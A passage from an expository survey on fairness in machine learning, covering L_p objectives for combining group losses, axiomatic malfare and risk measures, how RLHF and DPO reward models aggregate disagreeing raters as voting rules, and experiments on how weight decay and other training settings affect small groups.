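Here $\varepsilon=0$ imposes no constraint and $\varepsilon=1$ requires complete equality. The three loan models reach values of about 0.72, 0.98 and 1, so a lender who requires at least 0.9 would rule out the first and choose the second, which has the lower total of the remaining two. This scale is easier to read than $p$, and the total never falls as $\varepsilon$ increases, so a planner can trace the trade-off step by step. But somebody still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the constraint can force a bad choice. Suppose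 only two models were available, one with error rates of 8% for group A and 20% for group B, and the other with 20% for both. A requirement of 0.9 would force the lender to take the second, which is worse for group A and no better for group B. No $L_p$ objective would rank the second model above the first.

Gupta and colleagues try to avoid the choice of $p$ by giving decision-makers a short list of solutions, called a portfolio. For every $p$, it must contain a solution whose score, the $L_p$ norm of the groups' losses, is within a fixed factor of the best possible. The $L_p$ norm of a given set of losses never rises as $p$ increases, and with $N$ groups the sum is at most $N$ times the largest loss. The best achievable score therefore falls by a factor of at most $N$ between $p=1$ and infinity. The algorithm starts with the best solution for $p=1$ and adds a new one each time the best score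 has fallen by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance, so the number of solutions grows only with the logarithm of $N$. With 16 groups and $\varepsilon=1$, the best score can halve at most four times, so five solutions are enough, provided that the planner can solve the problem exactly for any given $p$.

*Socially Fair and Hierarchical Facility Location Problems* (2022), an earlier version of this work, shows that in some cases no single solution does well for all values of $p$. Gupta and colleagues prove that for some problems the list of solutions must grow with the logarithm of the number of groups.

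One test of the method used a plan to add 10 pharmacies to 206 existing chain stores in Mississippi. Residents were divided into 16 groups by congressional district, poverty and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. A "medical desert" was defined as an area with a poverty rate above 20% that is more than 2 miles from a chain pharmacy if urban, or more than 10 miles if rural. All the plans reduced the number of deserts from 348 to between 297 and 305, so an official who looked only at that number would see almost no difference between them. But the average distance to a pharmacy for poor rural residents of the fourth district fell by 14% at $p=1$, by 10% at $p=5.4$ and by less than 1% under L-infinity. For poor rural residents of the second district, the reduction rose from 12% at $p=1$ to 19% under L-infinity. The final choice is still a value judgement, but the list of solutions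 lets officials argue about these gains and losses directly, which seems more useful than arguing about whether $p$ should be 5 or 13.

### What axioms can settle

Another approach is to list properties that any reasonable social objective should have and find the formulas that satisfy them. Economists have done this for welfare functions, which combine people's levels of wellbeing. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) adapts their axioms to losses and calls the result a malfare function, a measure of overall harm.

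The route from the axioms to a formula is short. First, if a group's loss is the same under two models, that group should not affect which model ranks higher. With three or more groups, and given that the ranking changes smoothly and that more loss is never better, this means we can compare models by a sum $\sum_i w_i f(h_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight of group $i$. Next, the ranking should not depend on the unit, so measuring losses in minutes or hours gives the same answer. Only powers and the logarithm satisfy this. If we also want the score to be 5 whenever every group's loss is 5, we get the power mean:

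$$M_p(h;w)=\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Finally, moving some harm from a worse-off group to a better-off one, without changing the weighted total or reversing their order, should not make the score worse. This requires $p\ge 1$ for harms and $p\le 1$ for benefits. With equal weights, a power mean ranks models exactly as the $L_p$ norm does. The axioms therefore give a reason to use powers, which partly answers the question that Sundar and colleagues left open, but they don't determine the value of $p$ within these ranges.

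Cousins shows that minimising harm is generally not equivalent to maximising benefit, with accuracy as the benefit, unless the objective is the plain average or the worst-off group. For example, minimising the power mean of the error rates at $p=2$ selects the second loan model (13% and 16%) over the first (8% and 20%). Maximising the geometric mean of the accuracies, a standard welfare function, selects the first, because $0.92\times0.80=0.736$ is larger than $0.87\times0.84=0.731$. The results differ because power means respond to ratios, and the same gap between groups is a larger ratio in errors than in accuracies. In the first model, group B's error rate is two and a half times group A's, but A's accuracy is only 15% higher than B's. Cousins adds that losses with no upper limit, such as squared error, may be impossible to convert into non-negative benefits without changing which model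 is best.

*Fairness Risk Measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) starts from a different set of axioms. It borrows from finance, where analysts combine the possible losses on an investment into one risk score. The paper treats each group's average loss as a possible outcome and the group's share of the population as the probability of that outcome. Its seven axioms include convexity, since otherwise developers could improve the score simply by dividing people into finer groups. Another, aversity, requires the score to exceed the average loss whenever the groups' losses differ. A score that meets the axioms equals the average loss plus a penalty for how much the groups' losses differ.

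Their main example is conditional value at risk, which is the average loss of the worst-off fraction of people, assigning each person their group's loss. Using the first loan model and the true group sizes, the worst-off tenth are all in group B, so the score is 20%. The worst-off fifth contains equal numbers from both groups and scores 14%, while the whole population scores 9.2%. The fraction plays much the same role as $p$ but has a more direct meaning.

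Some penalties on differences between groups are unacceptable because they can favour a model that harms one group without helping the other. One example is the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation. With two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between their losses. If the error rates are 8% for group A and 20% for group B, the score is $14+6\lambda$, which at $\lambda=1$ equals group B's rate. At $\lambda=2$ the score is 26, but a model with error rates of 20% for both groups gets a better score of 20, even though it is worse for group A and no better for group B. Williamson and Menon leave this measure out of their class, though they don't claim that only measures within the class are legitimate.

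The two lists of axioms conflict. Williamson and Menon require that adding 10 points to every group's loss should add exactly 10 to the score. Power means with $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity fail this requirement because they respond to ratios. The plain average meets it but fails aversity. Only the worst-off group's loss satisfies both lists. Conditional value at risk breaks the rule that an unaffected group should not influence the ranking. For example, with three groups of equal size, models might be scored by the average of their two highest group losses. Losses of 0, 6 and 10 give a score of 8, while losses of 4, 4 and 10 give 7, so the second model is better. If the third group's loss is 0 under both models instead of 10, the scores are 3 and 4, and the first model is better. Whether that is a defect depends on whether we think a group's treatment should be judged partly by how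 other groups are doing, which is not a mathematical question.

### Limits with real data

The proofs assume known groups and known losses, but a developer has only a sample, and its labels may be as skewed as the job ratings in Suresh and Guttag's example. If a clinic knows only how long past appointments lasted, and doctors used to rush minority patients, giving them 10 minutes when they needed 20, a prediction of 10 minutes would count as correct under every norm in this section.

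Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, examine whether a developer who has correct labels but no information about groups can check that no group does much worse than average. They consider the largest gap between any group's average loss and the population's, where a group can be any set of people, however small. They prove that no method can reliably estimate this gap from a finite sample, because a sample can always miss a tiny group on which the model fails completely. The proof constructs two populations that can't be distinguished using a sample, one with a largest gap of at least one half and the other with a smaller one.

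The task becomes possible if small groups count for less. Khani and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its population share raised to a power $k$ between 0 and 1 (a different $k$ from the penalty strength above). A developer can then estimate the largest weighted gap, but the guarantee requires many more records when $k$ is small. Halving the margin of error multiplies the number of records the theorem requires by 16 at $k=1$ and by 64 at $k=\tfrac12$.

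The bound is also weaker for small groups, which are the hardest to study. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and the largest weighted gap at $k=\tfrac12$ is 0.1. A group that makes up a quarter of the population can then differ from the average by at most $0.1/\sqrt{0.25}=0.2$. For a group of 1% the bound is 1, which is true of any losses between 0 and 1. Developers can directly measure the groups they name, with ordinary sampling error, but they learn nothing this way about groups they didn't think to name.

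## Mathematical results: how a preference loss combines people who disagree

Developers who train a chatbot on people's opinions of its answers combine the views of people who disagree. A lender who adds up the losses of different groups knows that there are groups to weigh, but these developers can easily combine views without noticing, because the usual loss function already determines how to do it.

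### From comparisons to a chatbot

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue a text but doesn't reliably give answers that people like. Developers therefore tune it, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices developers train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

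$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. If the rater chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L=\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy from the loan example, applied to a choice between two answers.

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. If this training fully succeeds, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward 0.3 higher than a rival's multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by about 20. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step can magnify small errors in the rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model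 and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, with the same loss and, in theory, the same result.

### One reward as a voting rule

The loss does not include the rater's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

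At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's reward is zero. This means that each answer's predicted win rates against its rivals add up to the same total as its actual win rates. The predicted total rises with the answer's reward, so answers with higher actual totals get higher rewards.

Suppose 60% of raters rank X over Y over Z, and 40% rank Y over Z over X.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Sum of win rates |
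|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Y | 40% | | 100% | 1.4 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | | 0.4 |

X beats each rival by 60 to 40, yet Y gets the top reward. If we set X's reward to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for Y and −1.24 for Z. These rewards imply that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, but only 40% do. Three rewards cannot reproduce all three of these win rates, so the fit spreads the error over the three pairs. At $\beta=0.1$, a chatbot that originally gave the three answers equally often would give Y about 95% of the time.

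If the developers drop Z from the comparisons, the same training produces a chatbot that gives X about 98% of the time, although no rater has changed their mind. The set of answers compared is therefore a design choice too.

How often raters compare each pair also affects which answer gets the top reward. If they see the pair X and Y more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, X comes first even with Z included. Near-copies matter too, because a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. If three paraphrases of Y are added and raters are indifferent between the versions, X's sum rises to 3.0 but Y's only to 2.9, so Y loses first place because it appeared too often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody then has to define how similar answers must be to count as close.

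Many developers clean the labels by taking a majority vote among the raters for each pair and training only on the result. This can also change which answer ranks first. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. X beats both of its rivals, so it ranks first.

Real reward models also break the theorem's last condition, because they score all answers with one set of weights. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites later work showing that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can prevent this.

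### Is the average a bad compromise?

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same example with three colours and treats the result as a flaw. But 40% of raters rank X last, and nobody ranks Y last. The Borda count here protects the minority from its last choice, so the example doesn't support the objection that the method is unfair to minorities.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot that learns from its customers' preferences. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose, with invented values, that the information is worth −1 point to each of the 80% who don't need it and 20 points to each of the other 20%. Showing it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but it gets the lower reward because four in five comparisons go against it, and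 comparisons don't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer.

Averaging is defensible where raters differ only by noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the random part of raters' judgements has the same distribution for every answer and is independent between answers, the rewards rank answers by their average value to raters, under mild conditions. Averaging may suit questions such as which of two summaries is more accurate. It is also simple, and doesn't require developers to ask raters for their age, religion or income.

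The clash between X and Y may also be uncommon. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that an answer that beats every rival also has the highest Borda count if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In the example, X would have to beat Z at least as heavily as Y does, which is 100%, but X gets only 60%. In real ranked-choice elections, *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found that two versions of the Borda count passed over a majority winner in only 3 of 228 cases. But elections have a short, fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce endless answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, under several models of how preferences vary, the chance that any answer beats all the others tends to zero as the number of answers grows and the number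 of raters stays fixed (at three or more), so there will often be no majority winner to pass over.

### Tests on trained models

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) ran the closest test of the theory so far in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. They used DPO to tune Qwen and Mistral models on rankings from CoVal, an OpenAI data set with 1,399 prompts, four answers to each and about 17 raters per prompt. The tuned models' probabilities closely matched the Bradley-Terry formula's predictions. This is good evidence that the voting rule operates in real language models, at least when raters rank a few fixed answers. Ordinary tuning data cover only a tiny share of possible answers, so a model must generalise from other prompts, and the formula does not account for that generalisation.

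Holliday and colleagues also found that DPO is less like a Borda count than people often assume. In a standard probabilistic version of the Borda count, adding a rater who ranks an answer first cannot lower that answer's probability. Under DPO it can, because the same ranking also changes the rewards of the other answers, and the original model may give one of them a much higher probability. In one CoVal case, calculated with Mistral's original probabilities, adding such a rater cut the answer's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. A single rater made a noticeable difference on at most 332 of the 1,399 prompts. At $\beta=0.1$, between 14% and 20% of those prompts had some reversal of this kind. The reversals were negligible when the original model gave every answer the same probability.

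Evidence from larger groups of raters is harder to interpret. *PEBS* (2026) trained one reward model on the pooled choices of 1,113 people from PRISM, a collection of ratings from 75 countries. The model predicted 64% of the choices of 278 other people, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors must come from disagreement between people, but noise and a weak model would also cause errors. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that tuning moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people and away from those of older and religious people. If the raters were mostly liberal and educated, any voting rule could have produced that shift.

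*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) varied the mix of raters. GPT-4 simulated the raters, with instructions that gave two groups different preferences, and a single reward model was trained on both groups' preferences. The last column of the table below weights each group's accuracy by its share of the raters.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average weighted by share |
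|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Going from equal groups to ten to one takes the minority from 70% to below chance, while the weighted average hardly moves.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose replacing the average reward with the worst-off group's reward, just as the L-infinity norm replaces the average loss with the largest loss. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, needs no group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats the assignment and refitting. The chatbot then trains on whichever group currently gets the lowest reward.

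In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each tuned model's answers beat the original model's. For the minority, MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% to 46% for a single reward trained on a ten-to-one mix. The majority's win rates did not fall. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on equal numbers of raters from each group, and a single reward trained on the same balance won 52% to 54% of the time for the minority, so recruiting a balanced set of raters might achieve much of the gain. With only 50 test prompts, the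 remaining advantage of 2 to 8 points could be chance.

The objective also ignores group size. If a first choice is worth 2 points, a second 1 and a last 0, the best max-min policy in the earlier example is to give X a third of the time and Y two thirds, so both groups average 1.33 points. This policy would still be the best if the minority were 1% of raters instead of 40%.

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would fit its choices equally well but could change which group counts as worst off, so developers have to choose a common scale that the data do not supply. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a weighted average (strictly, an affine combination) is the only way to combine rewards that always leads to the same best policy, whichever rewards consistent with the data one uses. This result is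 perhaps the strongest technical argument for averaging.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this problem by comparing groups' losses instead of their rewards. The method requires a group label for every comparison, adds the label to the prompt, and gives more weight during training to groups whose losses have been high. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the worst-off country's loss and accuracy improved and the gap between countries narrowed. The method helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and it may lower average performance. Ramesh and colleagues therefore suggest a setting that balances average performance against the worst-off group's, but leave open how to choose it.

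The test also leaves out disagreement within each country, because the "preferred" answer was the most common one there. The prompt includes the country, so the model can learn a different answer for each country. In the earlier example, it could give X to one group and Y to the other, but this avoids the conflict only if the chatbot knows which group a user belongs to.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

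Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign to developers that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the judgements. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and trained the model without labels showing which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined.

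They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. A distributional model did so in 32.1% when it ranked answers by their mean reward, but in only 13.4% when it ranked them by a reward near the bottom of the distribution. The distributional model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2% with either ranking method, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

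The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles groups of people. Ranking by the bottom of the distribution also favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot trained this way would still leave out the information, because the worst result of including it is a loss of 1 point and the worst result of leaving it out is 0.

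Another proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no rewards and looks for a chatbot whose answers raters prefer at least half the time to those of any competing chatbot. In the earlier example, without a penalty for leaving the original model, it would always give X, which 40% of raters rank last. But Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that it has essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit when each rater makes one comparison. The guarantee for RLHF and DPO is weaker, and much weaker when the chatbot must stay close to the original model. Still, if raters almost always notice large differences in benefit (a sensitivity of 10 on the paper's scale), in some cases no method achieves more than about a fifth of the best possible average.

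The result of Nash learning can also depend on the order of the data. Holliday and colleagues split one prompt's raters into two batches and calculated the result of training on one batch and then the other. One order led to one answer with near certainty, and reversing the order led to a different answer. In theory, the result of DPO does not depend on the order.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers have not yet applied such methods to widely available models. An easier first step may be to ask each rater for more than one comparison. With only one per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can, under some assumptions, reveal the mix of preferences in the population, which would let developers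 optimise whichever objective they choose. Developers would need to record which comparisons came from the same person.

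## Controlled experiments on weight penalties and other training settings

The formulas for weight penalties assumed simple models with uncorrelated features. To learn how a penalty affects a neural network, researchers train the network several times on the same data, change one setting between runs and compare the results by group. Because only that setting changes, the experiment can show that it causes a disparity. The results so far look contradictory. A stronger L2 penalty more than doubled a language model's loss when rare words counted as much as common ones. It made almost no difference to most of the image models in a large benchmark, and in another experiment it cut the worst-group error by more than three quarters.

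### Rare words in language models

In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) studied weight decay, the usual L2 penalty in neural networks, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and most tokens in its vocabulary are rare. The researchers trained four models with 270 million to 3 billion weights on 25,000 IMDB film reviews, or on a larger set of 75,000, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

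The experiments use two measures of loss. The usual average weights every token occurrence equally, so common words dominate it. The balanced version averages the loss over each token type's occurrences and then across types, so a word that appears twice counts as much as "the".

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
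| Loss averaged by token type | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.163 |
| Token accuracy | 98.80% | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.76% | 98.71% |

As weight decay rose from 0 to 1, the average loss grew by a third, while the balanced loss, which counts every token type equally, grew by about 150%. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from 95% to 93% on the usual average, but from 94% to 85% on the balanced one. The loss rose sharply on tokens that appeared only one to three times and hardly changed on tokens that appeared tens of thousands of times.

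A plausible reason is that decay shrinks weights at every step, while the model has few chances to restore the weights that a rare word depends on. At the learning rate in this experiment, a weight that received no other updates would lose about 22% of its size over the run with a decay of 1.0, and about 2.5% with a decay of 0.1. This shrinkage depends on the decay, the learning rate and the number of steps, so a decay of 0.1 may not be mild in a much longer run.

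Pinto and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation, which changes part of the earlier picture of L2. In the clinic example, an L2 penalty shrank a small group's correction but never removed it. In a network with several layers it can. Suppose that the correction is the product of two weights, $w=ab$, and the penalty is $\tfrac{k}{2}(a^2+b^2)$. For any given $w$, the penalty is smallest when $a$ and $b$ have the same absolute value, and it then equals $k|w|$, which is an L1 penalty. In the simplified network that they analyse, training ignores token $j$ altogether if its number of appearances $n_j$ satisfies

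$$n_j\le \lambda_W\lambda_H N^2\,\frac{V-1}{V}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $V$ is the number of token types, and $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are the penalties on the last layer's weights and on the features that feed into it. Making both penalties ten times stronger raises the cut-off a hundredfold. Real language models meet neither of the proof's two assumptions, which are that each example's features can be set freely and that there are at least as many feature dimensions as token types.

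The experiment has several limits. The smaller models went through the 25,000 reviews about 26 times and nearly memorised them, whereas developers of large language models typically train in a single pass. All the losses in the table were measured on the training text, so they cannot show whether decay helped or hurt on rare words in new text. Improving performance on new text is the usual reason for using a penalty. Accuracy barely changed, because the correct token usually remained the most likely one even when the model gave it a lower probability.

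Results for rare tokens also don't directly show how a model treats different groups of people, because a rare token might be part of a Yoruba surname or just a misspelling. Pinto and colleagues argue that common tokens often reflect the language of majority groups, which is reasonable, but they did not compare dialects or groups of speakers. A direct test would be to train the same model with several levels of weight decay and measure its loss on new text from each group.

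They also describe an earlier result by Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, who found that more weight decay made an image classifier perform worse on certain ImageNet classes. Uneven class sizes make the effect stronger. Yann LeCun, who blamed biased data in a 2020 tweet, thus co-wrote research showing that a training setting can determine which classes a model does badly on. Those classes are mostly objects and animals, so the result provides little evidence about groups of people.

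### Weight decay in image models of people

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared groups of people directly. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, has seven image data sets. CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace and Facet contain photographs of people, grouped by gender except in UTKFace, where the groups are white people and everyone else. HAM10000 and Fitz17k contain images of skin conditions, grouped by age and skin type. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, grouped by background.

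The main experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the overall score and the gap between the two groups' scores for models trained with no weight penalty, an L2 penalty or an L1 penalty. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for the two skin data sets, where they are AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one.

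| Data set | Overall, none | Overall, L2 | Overall, L1 | Gap, none | Gap, L2 | Gap, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.5 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| UTKFace | 93.1 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| FairFace | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Facet | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| HAM10000 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Fitz17k | 89.7 | 89.7 | 82.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
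| Waterbirds | 85.4 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Tan and colleagues used four fairness measures: the score gap, the worse-off group's score, demographic parity and a version of equalized odds. On the six data sets about people, this gives 24 comparisons between an L2 penalty and no penalty. The difference was below 0.5 points in 21 of them, and the other three did not stand out from the variation between repeated runs. Tan and colleagues conclude that developers can put less of their tuning effort into weight decay.

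This contradicts the language-model result less than it seems to. Tan and colleagues chose the strength of the L2 penalty by a search that went no higher than 0.01 and took both groups' performance into account. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a well-chosen penalty, not of making it ever stronger. Their groups were also far more common than a token that appears twice among millions. The smallest made up about 24% of its data set, and by the earlier formulas, a penalty should affect such a group almost the same way as one that makes up 50%.

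L1 had larger effects that are harder to interpret. On Fitz17k, it lowered the overall score by more than seven points and widened the gap between skin types, although that gap varied a lot between runs. Yet demographic parity and equalized odds both improved. On Waterbirds, L1 more than halved the accuracy gap compared with L2 and was fairer by three of the four measures. But it was less accurate for both groups, and the worse-off group's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.8%.

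### Optimisers and other settings

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, had clearer effects. On Facet, where the task is to say whether a face is visible, models trained with SGD and AdamW had almost the same overall accuracy, 67.6% and 67.5%. But the accuracy gap between men and women was 4.3 points with SGD and 6.8 with AdamW, and the worse-off group's accuracy was 64.3% and 62.2% respectively. This is probably the benchmark's best example of a setting that affects fairness while barely changing overall accuracy.

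No optimiser was best on every data set. SGD gave the smallest gap on CelebA, AdamW on FairFace and both skin data sets, and Adam on UTKFace and Facet. Tan and colleagues compared the effects of optimiser, batch size and model size, but not weight decay. The optimiser produced the largest spread in 23 of 35 combinations of data set and measure. But the spread among four optimisers tends to be larger than the difference between two penalty settings, even if both are mostly noise, so the benchmark does not rank the settings' effects exactly.

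They recommend tuning the learning rate along with the optimiser. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) also found that results were most sensitive to the learning rate. They tested seven training methods on four data sets that researchers often use to study worst-group error.

Larger models were not reliably fairer. Tan and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images, without training them further. Averaged over five data sets, the accuracy gap of LLaVA-1.6 rose from 3.9 points at 7 billion weights to 7.3 at 34 billion. For Gemma 3, it fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion weights to 3.2 at 27 billion.

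Random changes to the training images, such as rotations and shifts, helped more consistently. On FairFace they raised the worse-off gender's accuracy from 66.3% to 67.7%, but the gap between genders also grew, from 0.9 to 1.4 points, because the other gender gained more. Whether that is fairer depends on whether we care more about the gap or the worse-off group's accuracy.

### When a strong penalty helps the smallest group

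The largest benefits from an L2 penalty come from experiments with much smaller groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, so a model can do well on average by using gender as a clue. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or 0.9%. Getting all of them wrong would add less than a percentage point to a model's average error. The researchers also used Waterbirds, where only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

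The experiments compared average-loss training with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group, like the $L_\infty$ objective for groups. They tested each objective with the default L2 penalty of 0.0001, a strong penalty (0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds) and early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the training data completely. The table gives the worst-group error on new images.

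| Data set and objective | Default penalty | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, average loss | 58.9% | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 58.9% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| Waterbirds, average loss | 40.0% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 23.1% | 15.4% | 14.0% |

With the default penalty, the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, even in the smallest group, blond men. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so it made little difference whether the objective was the average loss or the worst group's loss. The networks had memorised the training images of blond men without learning a pattern that worked for new ones.

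A strong weight penalty prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so it gets some training images wrong, and the training objective affects which ones. On CelebA, the model trained on average loss classified only 40% of the worst-off group's training images correctly, compared with 93% for the model trained with group DRO. This difference carried over to new images in the strongly penalised models.

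With average-loss training on CelebA, the strong penalty reduced the average error from 5.2% to 4.2% but raised the worst-group error from 58.9% to 62.2%. A team that chose its penalty by average error would therefore have picked the strong one, which was worse for the smallest group. With group DRO, the average error rose slightly, from 5.3% to 6.5%.

The L2 result did not hold for BERT, a language model that Sagawa and colleagues tested on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts or follows from the other. A stronger L2 penalty left the worst-group error about the same or made it worse, but early stopping reduced it from 33.6% to 22.3% under group DRO.

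The newest figures for the image data are very similar. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reports that a strong weight penalty reduced group DRO's worst-group error from 58.0% to 14.6% on CelebA and from 23.5% to 15.8% on Waterbirds. The paper's own training method depended much less on the penalty. On CelebA, its worst-group error was 13.9% with a weak penalty and 12.5% with a strong one, but its average error was 9% to 10%, compared with 5% to 6% for group DRO.

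### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting is a simpler way than group DRO to give small groups more influence. It divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that every group counts equally. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested how reweighting interacts with the L2 penalty. For large networks, a strong penalty substantially lowered the worst-group error of reweighted models but raised their average error. Models trained on the average loss did badly on the worst group at every penalty strength. For networks too small to fit the training data perfectly, the penalty made little difference.

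The explanation is much the same as for group DRO. If a model has already fitted every example, multiplying a loss of nearly zero by 100 still gives nearly zero, so the example weights have little effect. Small networks can't fit every example, so the weights affect them even without a strong penalty. On CelebA, the smallest reweighted network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while large ones exceeded 60%.

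Subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, worked at almost any penalty strength. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, but its average error was 11.1%, more than twice the 4.6% of the best average-loss model.

The results of Idrissi and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty may help small groups even when developers don't reweight the data or use group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and data set, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they then allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points over the four data sets for reweighted groups, 10.3 for group DRO and 9.4 for ordinary average-loss training. It fell by only 1.5 points for subsampled groups, as the earlier work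 would predict.

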